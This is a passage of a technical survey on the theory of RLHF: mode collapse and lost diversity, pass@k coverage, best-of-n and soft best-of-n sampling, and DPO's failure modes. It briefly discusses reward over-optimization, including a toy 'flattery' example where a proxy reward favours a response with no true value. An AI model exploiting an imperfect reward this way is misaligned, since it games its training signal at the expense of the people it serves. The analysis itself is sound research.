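Under typicality bias, the optimal policy raises the reference probabilities of equally good responses to a power greater than 1, which gives the common ones a larger share. This generalizes the power distribution of Tomihari and Sato, whose reward was the log-probability alone. Unlike a pass/fail reward, typicality bias can therefore make an exactly optimal policy less diverse than its reference model even when true quality is equal.

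*Verbalized Sampling* estimated α from 6,874 pairs of HelpSteer responses that human raters had marked as equally correct. Raters still tended to find the more probable response more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from one pretrained model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using probabilities from another.

These estimates use average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Suppose two 200-token responses have equal quality and reference odds of 5 to 1, and β = 0.1. Using α = 0.57 directly in the formula gives an exponent of 6.7 and odds of about 48,000 to 1. If the raters' preference depends on the average per token, the effective α is 0.57/200, the exponent is 1.03, and the odds are only 5.2 to 1. With the same correction but β = 0.001, the exponent is 3.85 and the odds are about 490 to 1. The data support the direction of the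 bias, but how much diversity it removes depends heavily on β and response length.

HelpSteer also measures general helpfulness, not taste in stories or jokes, where variety matters most. Language models used as judges don't necessarily share the bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked their models which of two stories was better. No trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable story was even one percentage point higher than its pretrained version's, though the data can't rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs whose stories differed most.

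*Verbalized Sampling* also found that prompting can recover much of the lost diversity. Asking a model for several responses with their probabilities, instead of one response, increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The trained models could evidently still produce less typical responses.

### Collapse during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the loss of diversity to the gradient of average reward. As shown earlier, when two responses are equally good, this gradient raises the probability of the more common one faster. They point out that as the gap grows, later updates favor that response even more.

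The pass/fail toy case shows how strong the effect is. Following the exact gradient without a penalty gives these odds of B to C:

| Pass rate | Odds along the gradient path | Odds under the tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (reference) | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 90% | 19 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 99% | 61 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 190 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The odds keep growing without limit, but slowly, because the updates shrink as failures disappear. Near the end, a tenfold increase in the odds of passing raises the odds of B to C only about threefold. Much of the loss of variety thus comes from training to eliminate the last few failures, and stopping earlier would preserve more of it.

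The natural gradient would keep the odds at 5 to 1. Under the ordinary gradient, a correct KL penalty would eventually restore them, though a real run may stop long before then. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe collapse as inevitable whatever the regularization or optimization algorithm.

Their remedy divides each outcome's reward by its estimated probability. If 15 of 16 sampled responses give B and one gives C, each B response gets a reward of about 1.07 and the C response gets 16, before a cap on extreme values. The stable policy gives each outcome a probability proportional to its original reward. They tested the remedy on HypoSpace, a set of problems with many valid hypotheses, and measured the share of valid hypotheses the trained model produced. Both methods in this table also used a KL penalty.

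| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse-probability rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are far larger than MARA's on chat. They show that the low coverage was avoidable, but not what caused it, because the remedy changes both the optimum and the updates. The results on molecules are harder to interpret because REINVENT's results differ so much between experiments. On the harder of the two tasks, it found about one good molecule in 5,000 evaluations, whereas in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments it found a hundred in about 1,400.

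An earlier forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, attributes mode collapse to the way PPO-style methods compute advantages. Suppose the model completes "We had a" with "wedding" for a reward of 1 or "party" for 0.5. After a "party", the running estimate of average reward falls, so the next "wedding" again looks better than expected and gains more probability. This can repeat forever. The post proposes comparing each reward with the predicted reward for the same word, so that updates stop once the prediction is accurate. In the example, the policy then settles at about 62% "wedding", the same tilted distribution that an ordinary KL penalty specifies at β = 1.

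Commenters objected that the oscillating estimate comes from the example's extreme learning rate and doesn't cause the collapse. The example is also weak evidence of faulty training, because always answering "wedding" is optimal when rewards are unequal and there is no penalty. In the post's experiment, a tiny transformer played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. PPO quickly found the best strategy, while the modified method kept a mixed strategy but gave inconsistent results over ten trials. One of the post's two contributors later added that he had seen evidence that made him think RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed.

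### Coverage at many samples

Mathematics and programming allow a more exact test because a program can supply the reward. The pass@k score is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem with pass rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. The tilted distribution never lowers p, so at the exact optimum pass@k can't fall on any problem, for any k or β.

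*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by GRPO on mathematics. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter pretrained model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. Lucky guessing doesn't seem to explain this. Among the hardest problems that each model solved in a school mathematics set, the pretrained model gave at least one valid line of reasoning on 24 of 25, and the trained model on 23 of 25.

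Coverage can fall while accuracy rises only if training lowers the pass rate on some problems. Suppose a model passes one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 25.5% to 47.6%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%.

Sharpening towards likely responses can reduce a model's coverage of correct answers. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer to a problem 10% of the time, a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, and many rare wrong answers the rest of the time. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power and normalizing gives a power distribution with a pass rate of about 0.08%. A pass/fail tilt can't cause this loss of coverage. Tomihari and Sato cite an analysis by He and colleagues in which GRPO preferentially reinforces responses that are already probable, which would push training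 towards this kind of sharpening.

Another possible cause is generalization. J sets a target only for the training prompts, while Yue and colleagues measured coverage on separate benchmarks, so a policy could be optimal in training and still lose pass rate on new problems. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and cut off the least likely tokens, which makes rare correct answers rarer still. (They tried other temperatures too.)

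Later work shows that the decline doesn't always happen. Tomihari and Sato cite Liu and colleagues, who found that prolonged reinforcement learning can beat the pretrained model even at large k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both k = 1 and k = 256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. In its method, a teacher guides the model on problems near or beyond the model's limit, so the new ability may come from the teacher rather than the reward. Yue and colleagues also found that imitating a stronger teacher expands coverage.

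Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) improved both single-attempt and many-attempt scores on mathematics and database queries in *The Choice of Divergence* by replacing the reverse-KL penalty with other f-divergences and using samples from the initial model. They blame lost diversity on reverse KL being mode-seeking. With pass/fail rewards, though, the reverse-KL optimum never lowers a pass rate. A better explanation is that repeated exposure to the initial model's answers prevents losses during training.

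Some methods do have a less diverse optimum with pass/fail checking. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied training in which a model imitates a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. The copy sees common answers more often, and seeing an answer makes the copy more likely to give similar ones. Suppose the copy sees B five times in six and C otherwise, and that seeing either one doubles that answer's probability and halves the other's. Without an extra KL penalty, the optimal odds of B to C rise from 5:1 to 12.6:1. On science questions, this method beat GRPO with one attempt per question but gained much less from extra attempts.

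### Tests that separate the explanations

For pass/fail rewards, it is possible to test directly whether the optimal policy or the training process explains a model's low diversity, without training another model. One can sample many responses from the reference model, discard those that fail, and measure the variety of the rest, which follow the optimal policy in the limit of small β. If a trained model with a pass rate near 100% is about as varied as these responses, the optimal policy explains its low diversity. If it is clearly less varied, training is responsible for the difference. The comparison should use training prompts, so that generalization doesn't affect the result. Comparing the trained model only with unfiltered reference responses can't show which explanation is right, because discarding wrong answers also reduces variety.

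Small experiments comparing trained policies with a known optimum have produced different results. Nicolicioiu and colleagues used 100 possible actions, half of them in two separate rewarded groups. GRPO kept both groups at every positive β, as the optimal policy does, while self-distillation collapsed onto one. Sinha and colleagues used a grid where 35 paths lead to one outcome and 7 to another, with equal rewards. If the paths are equally long, the optimal policy under an entropy bonus over whole paths chooses the first outcome 83% of the time, but GRPO with an entropy bonus chose it nearly 100% of the time. In Dymetman's 27-sequence experiment, training also collapsed, although the objective didn't favour collapse.

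The task of outputting 1 or 2 provides similar evidence from a real language model. GX-Chen and colleagues present it as evidence that the optimum is narrow, and they write in the published abstract that the objective induces collapse regardless of the algorithm. But the two answers have equal rewards, so the optimum keeps the reference model's odds between them. Most runs collapsed onto 1, the answer that the reference model favoured, which could reflect either a reference model that very strongly favoured 1 or the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe. The remaining collapsed runs must have settled on 2. No tilted distribution prefers 2 when the reference model prefers 1, so those runs did not reach the optimum. Chance differences between sampled batches could explain them, and repeating the experiment with larger batches would test this.

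For rewards learned from human preferences, a narrow optimum is a more plausible cause of lost diversity, since small score differences and typicality bias both concentrate the optimal policy on fewer responses. Varying β would help separate the causes. The odds formula predicts how much the log-odds between two responses should change when β doubles, and a run whose collapse depends more on the random seed than on β hasn't reached the optimum.

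## Best-of-n compared with the optimal policy

Best-of-n changes no weights, so none of the training failures described so far can affect it. If its responses differ from those of π*, the cause must be the distribution it samples from. That distribution has an exact formula and, like π*, is a tilted distribution, but for a different reward.

### The distribution of the best response

Let F(y) be the probability that a response drawn from the reference model has a reward no higher than r(y), and let F⁻(y) be the probability that its reward is strictly lower. The best of n independent draws has a reward no higher than r(y) only if all n draws do, which happens with probability F(y)ⁿ. If no two responses have the same reward, subtracting gives the probability that best-of-n returns y, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show:

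π_n(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

In the toy case, F is 0.70 for A, 0.95 for B and 1 for C. Best-of-4 therefore returns A with probability 0.70⁴ = 0.240, B with probability 0.95⁴ − 0.70⁴ = 0.574, and C with probability 0.185.

Single responses to most prompts are so improbable that F and F⁻ are almost equal. The difference then becomes a derivative, and in the continuous limit

π_n(y) = π_ref(y) · n · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ = π_ref(y) · n · exp( (n − 1) · log F(y) )

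The best-of-n distribution is the tilted distribution for the reward log F(y), with β = 1/(n − 1) and Z = 1/n. So best-of-n maximizes a KL-penalized objective with log F in place of r. Since log F never exceeds zero, this objective has an optimal policy even when r is heavy-tailed and J has none.

F depends only on how a response ranks among the reference model's responses, whereas π* depends on differences in reward. Raising C's reward by any amount would leave best-of-4 unchanged. The discrete toy case also has effective rewards, equal to log(π_n/π_ref), which are −1.07, 0.83 and 1.31 for best-of-4. The step from A to B is four times as large as the step from B to C, although the original rewards are evenly spaced. This uneven spacing is why B gets 57% of the probability, when no tilt by the original reward gives it more than about 40%.

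Best-of-n coincides with π* for the original reward only if log F is a linear function of r. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this requires rewards to have an upper limit b and their distance below b to be exponentially distributed. If that distance averages 1, best-of-11 is exactly π* at β = 0.1. They also tested a discrete version with d equally likely responses. The match is no longer exact in that case, but they found that the KL divergence between the two policies shrinks as 1/d².

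With pass/fail rewards, best-of-n also exactly matches the tilted distribution for some β. This is because both best-of-n and tilting preserve the reference model's relative probabilities among responses with the same reward, and there are only two reward levels. But the matching β differs between prompts. If the reference model passes 10% of the time, best-of-22 passes 90% of the time, as does π* at β = 0.228. On a prompt with a 1% pass rate, best-of-22 passes 20% of the time, while π* at the same β passes 45% of the time.

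### KL divergence and win rate

Sampling from the reference model is equivalent to drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, with each response owning an interval as wide as its probability and the intervals sorted by reward. Best-of-n draws n such numbers and keeps the largest. The largest has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of its logarithm is −1/n. In the continuous limit, the KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) · log u, so

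KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The win rate is the chance that a best-of-n response beats a single reference response. It equals the average of u, which is n/(n + 1).

Beirami and colleagues showed that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact for language models, is only an upper bound. This is because the user sees only which interval the winning number fell in, not the number itself, and discarding information can never increase a KL divergence. In their example, the reference model gives two answers equally often, and one is better. Always giving the better answer would produce a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, so the true divergence can't exceed that. At n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.91 nats.

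The error is negligible when every response is improbable. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the highest probability of any single response. If δ is one in a billion and n is 1,000, this bound is 0.002 nats. For short answers, where the formula can be badly wrong, they propose an estimate based on the reference probability of the response that best-of-n selects. They conjecture that the estimate's average never falls below the true divergence, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with this. The win rate formula, n/(n + 1), also gives an upper bound. In the toy case, it gives 0.80 for best-of-4, while the actual win rate is 0.74 if ties count as half.

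### How much reward best-of-n gives up

The table compares best-of-n in the toy case with the tilted distribution, which earns the most reward possible at a given KL divergence.

| n | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | Highest possible at the same KL | True KL (nats) | KL formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.490, 0.412, 0.098 | 0.608 | 0.625 | 0.097 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.240, 0.574, 0.185 | 0.945 | 0.994 | 0.464 | 0.636 |
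| 16 | 0.003, 0.437, 0.560 | 1.557 | 1.597 | 1.578 | 1.835 |
| 64 | 0.000, 0.038, 0.962 | 1.962 | 1.963 | 2.775 | 3.175 |

At n = 4, the tilted policy with the same divergence as best-of-n has β = 0.763 and gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.302, 0.401 and 0.297. The two policies' expected rewards differ by only 0.049, but the tilted policy gives the best answer, C, 60% more often. At n = 64, both policies almost always answer C.

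The same pattern holds on a larger scale when rewards are normally distributed. Best-of-n gets 91% of the possible gain at n = 2 and 94% at n = 1,000 (3.24 of 3.44 standard deviations). But the rewards of individual responses are distributed quite differently. Best-of-1,000 rewards have a standard deviation of 0.35, while the tilted distribution keeps the reference model's standard deviation of 1. About 17% of the tilted policy's responses score below 2.5 and 14% score above 4.5. For best-of-1,000, both figures are below 0.5%. A developer who compared only average reward and KL divergence would miss this difference.

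Best-of-n is even closer to optimal when the goal is win rate. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) maximizes the win rate against the reference model at a given KL divergence, because preference data reveal rewards only up to an increasing transformation. A response's chance of winning is F(y), so the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(c · F(y)) for some constant c. Best-of-n has log F in the exponent instead of F, and the two have nearly the same slope close to F = 1, where most of the selected responses lie. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy with the same KL divergence wins 67.6%.

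The proof assumes continuous rewards with no ties, which is reasonable for long responses. Gui and colleagues describe best-of-n as essentially equivalent to the RLHF policy after a monotone transformation of the reward. This transformation discards all information about how much better one response is than another. Best-of-n is close to optimal for winning comparisons, which is a different goal from earning a high average of the original reward.

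### Long responses

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that best-of-n and π* for the original reward become equivalent in one sense as responses get longer. They assume that the reference model draws each of a response's m tokens independently from the same distribution, and that the total reward is the sum of separate token rewards. They let n grow as exp(mδ), so that both methods have a KL budget of δ nats per token. As m increases, the proportions of different tokens in a best-of-n response converge to those under π*. The two methods' average rewards per token also converge.

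The identity for J implies that a policy with nearly the same reward as π*, within the same KL budget, has a small KL divergence to π*. In the toy case at n = 4, the reward gap of 0.049 divided by β gives 0.064 nats.

The theorem shows that the divergence per token, KL(π_n ‖ π*)/m, vanishes, but the divergence between whole responses need not. With normally distributed rewards, the whole-response divergence is about 0.67 nats at n = 1,000 and about 1 nat at n = 1,000,000, and it keeps growing very slowly. Yang and colleagues also give a small example in which best-of-n and π* differ in the dependence between tokens. With two independent tokens and n = 2, best-of-n produces the most rewarding token in each position 33% of the time and in both positions 7.8% of the time. The second figure would be 11.2% if best-of-n kept the tokens independent, as π* always does under their assumptions.

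In a real language model, each token depends on the earlier ones. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to sources with memory, where each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens and the reward is a sum of local terms. The per-token divergence again goes to zero. The extension removes the least realistic assumption about the language model, but the reward must still be local, and a typical reward model scores a response as a whole. The limit also requires responses much longer than the memory, whereas each token from a language model can usually depend on the entire response so far.

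The required n is the larger practical obstacle. At a tenth of a nat per token, a 200-token response has a budget of 20 nats, or an n of about 500 million. Suppose a response is 100 fair coin flips and the reward is the share of heads. Best-of-n over whole responses needs roughly three million responses to raise that share to 75%. Drawing two flips at each position and keeping the better one achieves the same share with 200 flips in total. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses an additive reward of this kind to explain why selecting whole blocks becomes inefficient as they get longer. Selecting shorter pieces requires a way to score unfinished text, which is artificially easy in this example.

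Yang and colleagues also tested cases outside the theorem, using randomly generated reference distributions and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible responses, the KL divergence from best-of-n to π* never exceeded 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten responses, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The first result may partly reflect their use of logarithms of random probabilities as rewards. If those probabilities came from normalizing uniform random numbers, the rewards would have almost exactly the distribution for which Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that the two policies coincide. Normally distributed rewards give a much larger divergence at the same n.

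### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

To avoid drawing n responses each time, several groups have trained models to produce the best-of-n distribution directly. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) minimizes the KL divergence from the policy to the best-of-n distribution, which replaces the usual reward with log F. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) also trains towards the best-of-n distribution and bases the training signal on a response's quantile among reference responses.

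In experiments by Gui and colleagues, two objectives with the same optimal policy gave different results. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue and summarization with n = 8. Supervised training on the best of each eight responses has the best-of-8 distribution as its exact optimum, yet it barely improved on the reference model. They then added a term based on pairs of the best and worst responses. Under the best-of-8 distribution, the log-odds of the best response over the worst should exceed their reference value by 18.15 on average, and the added term penalizes deviations from that number. The combined method, BoNBoN, came much closer to best-of-8 in win rate and response length. Both objectives had the same optimal policy and started from the same model, so the difference must come from training. The pairs also used data that plain supervised training discards.

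### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n differs from best-of-n only in the selection step. It draws n responses from the reference model, then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). With n = 1, this is the reference model. As β approaches zero with n fixed, it becomes best-of-n, and as n grows with β fixed, it approaches π* for the original reward.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that

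KL(π* ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ log( 1 + v/n )

where v is the variance of exp(r/β) under the reference model divided by the square of its mean. In the toy case at β = 1, v is 0.725. With n = 4, the bound is 0.167 nats and the actual divergence is 0.041. Soft best-of-4 gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.509, 0.370 and 0.121, so it is still well short of π* (0.400, 0.389, 0.211). Its average reward is 0.612, compared with a maximum of 0.613 at the same divergence from the reference model. With few samples, then, it behaves much like the optimal policy for a stronger penalty.

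A simple case shows that the divergence can shrink faster than 1/n, contrary to the paper's argument. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" half the time and exp(r/β) is 3 for "yes" and 1 for "no". Then the probability of "yes" is 75% under π*, and under soft best-of-n it is 69.4% at n = 4 and 72.4% at n = 8. The KL divergence falls from 0.0077 to 0.0017 nats, more than fourfold when n doubles, which fits a rate of 1/n². The paper's formula for two-response cases would give 0.031 at n = 8, but its upper bound on the divergence remains valid.

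For rewards between 0 and 1, v is at most sinh²(1/(2β)). This bound is about 5,500 at β = 0.1, so a close match may need tens of thousands of samples, and about 7 × 10¹³ at β = 0.03. A procedure that only selects among n draws can't avoid this difficulty, because it can't increase any response's probability by more than a factor of n. If π* depends on responses that the reference model gives once in a billion draws, neither version of best-of-n will reproduce it.

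### Imperfect rewards

Best-of-n multiplies no response's probability by more than n, which also limits the effect of errors in the reward model. Let ε² be the mean squared difference between the learned and true rewards on the reference model's responses. On best-of-n's responses, the mean squared error is then at most nε², and the average error is at most ε√n. The same bounds hold for π* if n is replaced by the earlier cap on amplification, which is about 22,000 for a reward range of 1 and β = 0.1.

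Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, combine this error with the risk of drawing too few good responses. They compare best-of-n with any policy one might hope to match, and let C be one plus that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and taking rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall in true reward is at most

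C/n + ε√n

The first term falls with n and the second rises, so the bound is smallest at an intermediate n, where it is proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better than this in general, whereas the best possible method achieves √C · ε. Cutting the reward model's error to a tenth reduces the bound on the loss tenfold for the best method but less than fivefold for best-of-n. But if the policy to be matched never multiplies a reference probability by more than a modest factor, best-of-n with a well-chosen n does about as well as any method could.

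The method with the better rate draws responses from the optimal policy for a chi-squared penalty. It estimates the normalizing constant from one batch of responses and accepts or rejects responses from another. With rewards between 0 and 1, this takes on the order of 1/β samples, because the chi-squared optimum amplifies probabilities only linearly in the reward. Drawing more samples doesn't push the policy towards reward errors, because β, not n, sets the strength of optimization. On school mathematics problems scored by an open reward model, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while accuracy under the chi-squared method levelled off.

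In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reply that a well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the chi-squared method in those experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed. To explain this, they change both measures in the theory, judging a policy by its win rate against the reference model and a reward model by how often it misorders two responses from the reference model. On these measures, best-of-n with the right n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than the alternative they propose.

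The two results don't conflict. The argument against best-of-n relies on rare responses whose true reward is far from the estimate. Such responses hardly affect a win rate, which counts every loss equally, however bad the response. Win rate suits matters of taste, where labelers can only say which response they prefer, but it is a poor measure when a few responses could do serious harm.

Even for win rate, too large an n leads to over-optimization. Sriraman and Block therefore propose drawing N responses and returning a random one from the top 1/M of them. As N grows, this approaches the reference model restricted to its highest-scoring 1/M, which never multiplies a response's probability by more than M. The method has a lower win rate than best-of-n at nearly the same KL divergence. Choosing from the top quarter wins 87.5% of the time at 1.39 nats, while best-of-10 wins 90.9% of the time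 at 1.40 nats.

Best-of-n ignores the size of reward differences, which can even help when the reward is wrong. In the earlier flattery example, where only B has any true value, tilting by the proxy gives B at most 40% of the time. Best-of-6 gives B 62% of the time, because it responds only to C's rank and C is rare. From n = 28 onwards, best-of-n gives B less often than the reference model does. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies soft best-of-n with an imperfect reward and finds, in theory and experiments, that its random selection reduces over-optimization, especially when the proxy is poor.

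## DPO compared with the optimal policy

DPO starts from the formula for π*. With ideal preference data and an unrestricted policy class, the policy that minimizes its loss is π*. Real data and networks don't meet these conditions, so the loss may have no minimizer, many minimizers, or one that earns less reward than the reference model.

### Deriving the loss

The closed form expresses each reward in terms of the optimal policy, as r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. The term with Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards:

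r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β · log( π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁) ) − β · log( π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂) )

This cancellation makes DPO practical, because Z is too expensive to compute. The Bradley–Terry probability that a labeler prefers y₁ to y₂ can be written as σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training, π, in place of π* and minimize the average over labelled pairs of

−log σ( β · log( π(w)/π_ref(w) ) − β · log( π(l)/π_ref(l) ) )

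Here w is the preferred response and l the rejected one. The quantity β · log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward.

In the toy case at β = 1, the implicit rewards of π* are −0.559, 0.441 and 1.441 for A, B and C. These are the original rewards minus the constant log Z, so they predict the same labeler choices as the original rewards. If labelers choose at the predicted rates, π* minimizes the average loss, because the average of −log(predicted probability) is lowest when the predictions match the true rates.

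The DPO loss contains no KL penalty, and β only converts implicit rewards into log-ratios. The same implicit rewards fit the labels best at every β, so halving β doubles the log-ratios. DPO therefore keeps the policy near the reference model only if the implicit rewards that best fit the labels are moderate.

For the minimizer to equal the RLHF optimum for the true reward, four conditions are enough:

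1. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Comparisons link all the responses to a prompt, directly or through a chain.
3. There are enough labels for the observed preference rates to match the true ones.
4. The policy class contains π*.

### Preferences that no reward can express

Suppose labelers prefer B to A, C to B and C to A, each 73% of the time. The ordering is consistent, but no rewards can produce these rates under the Bradley–Terry model. The first two rates each imply a reward difference of 1, so C's reward should exceed A's by 2, and labelers should prefer C to A 88% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts rates of 66%, 66% and 80%.

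Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this kind of inconsistency. They add up the log-odds of preference around each triangle of responses, which gives 1 in the example, and average the squared sums. This average is zero exactly when the preferences fit some reward. They bound DPO's excess loss by one term for the limits of the network and another for this inconsistency. A larger network can shrink only the first term.

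Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, as long as RLHF uses the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward and such a reward exists. Under these conditions, a wrong model leads to the same errors in both methods.

Those errors can be mild. When every pair is equally common, the fitted rewards rank responses by their average win rate. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report an example with four responses in which DPO favours one that beats only one rival, 99% of the time, and loses to the other two 75% of the time. Another response beats each of its rivals 75% of the time. Exact training on evenly spread comparisons would have ranked this response highest, so uneven sampling or incomplete training probably contributed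 to DPO's choice.

### Labels that all point one way

If labelers always prefer C to A, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss on this pair falls to 0.01 when the log-ratio of C exceeds that of A by 46 nats, and to 0.001 at 69 nats. A network that gives every response positive probability can always lower the loss further by widening the gap, so the loss has no minimizer. Changing β changes how fast the gap grows, but it still grows without bound.

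Small samples can produce unanimous labels even when opinions differ. If 80% of people prefer C to A, three labelers will all choose C about half the time. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, which can't show any disagreement.

For one prompt with a finite set of responses, the DPO loss has a unique minimizer among policies with positive probabilities if and only if, for every division of the responses into two groups, each group has won at least one comparison against the other. If one group has won comparisons against the other but never lost one, raising all of its implicit rewards by the same amount always lowers the loss, so no minimizer exists. If the two groups have never been compared, changing the gap between their implicit rewards does not affect the loss, so any minimizer is one of infinitely many.

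Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a small policy on three responses, with one label for each pair and labels that ranked the responses consistently. DPO converged to always giving the top response, at every β. They proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which uses a squared loss to pull the log-ratio gap towards 1/(2β) instead of infinity. With two responses, a uniform reference model and unanimous labels, the IPO optimum gives the preferred response 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. IPO optimizes J with a different reward, the probability that a response is preferred to a random one from the data. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so an optimal policy always exists.

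RLHF would have the same problem if its reward model fitted one-sided labels perfectly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF does better in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite and the KL penalty effective. DPO has no separate reward model to regularize.

### Responses that nobody compared

Suppose labelers compare C with A many times, choosing C 88% of the time, but never see B. At β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the odds of C to A are 0.528, as they are under π*. B can have any probability, so the policies (0.400, 0.389, 0.211) and (0.0065, 0.99, 0.0035) over (A, B, C) both minimize the loss.

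*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch et al., 2024) examines the common case in which each response appears in only one labelled pair. If each response has its own parameter, the DPO loss approaches its lowest value whenever the rejected responses approach zero probability and the preferred ones keep some probability. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to responses outside the data, leaving the preferred responses extremely rare.

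*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) argues that this makes DPO less safe than RLHF. The paper proves that every policy RLHF can reach also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss can't be reached by RLHF. In its counterexample, the reference model gives each of two responses half the time and never gives a third, and the only preference label favors the first over the second. A policy that gives the third response 90% of the time can still minimize the DPO loss. RLHF rules this policy out because its KL penalty would be infinite.

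The counterexample needs a reference probability of exactly zero, which standard language models never assign. If the third response has even a tiny reference probability, a reward model fitted to the same label could give it an enormous reward, and RLHF would then favour it too. In principle, the two methods are equally unconstrained, but in practice RLHF has two constraints that DPO lacks. The reward model has to score the third response from its text, and reinforcement learning applies the KL penalty to whatever the policy generates.

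Whether training ends at one of the bad minimizers depends on the network. If every response has its own logit, a gradient step on one pair raises the preferred logit and lowers the rejected one by the same amount. The preferred response therefore always gains probability, and with only one pair its probability approaches 1. A network with shared parameters can also change the logits of responses outside the data. Xu and colleagues tested small networks on eight prompts with eight responses each. DPO raised the probability of one response that the data did not cover from 11% to 23%. The reward model had similar errors, but PPO's KL penalty limited their effect.

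### A policy class without the optimum

Even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO can give a poor result if the network can't represent π*. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then finds the implicit reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. As shown earlier, RLHF with the same network instead finds the policy with the smallest KL divergence to π*, regardless of how often each pair appears.

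In their example, three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It can therefore favour the best response only by making the second-best rarer. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first should be preferred 73% of the time, and to match this the implicit reward difference, βθ, must equal 1. DPO therefore sets θ to 1/β, which is positive, so the best response becomes rarer. The table gives the results at β = 1.

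| Policy | Probabilities of the three responses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.00 |
| DPO, only the first and third compared | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.205, 0.481, 0.314 | 2.17 |
| Maximizer of J within the class | 0.091, 0.664, 0.245 | 2.42 |
| π* | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | 2.58 |

If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction once comparisons of the first and third responses make up more than about 65% of the data. RLHF with the true reward can't end below the reference model's average reward in any class that contains the reference model, because the reference model itself would then have a higher J. Gopalan and colleagues describe earlier work by Song and colleagues, which argued that DPO needs a reference model that covers every response any policy in the class might favour.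 The example shows that this coverage isn't enough, since a uniform reference model provides it as well as possible.

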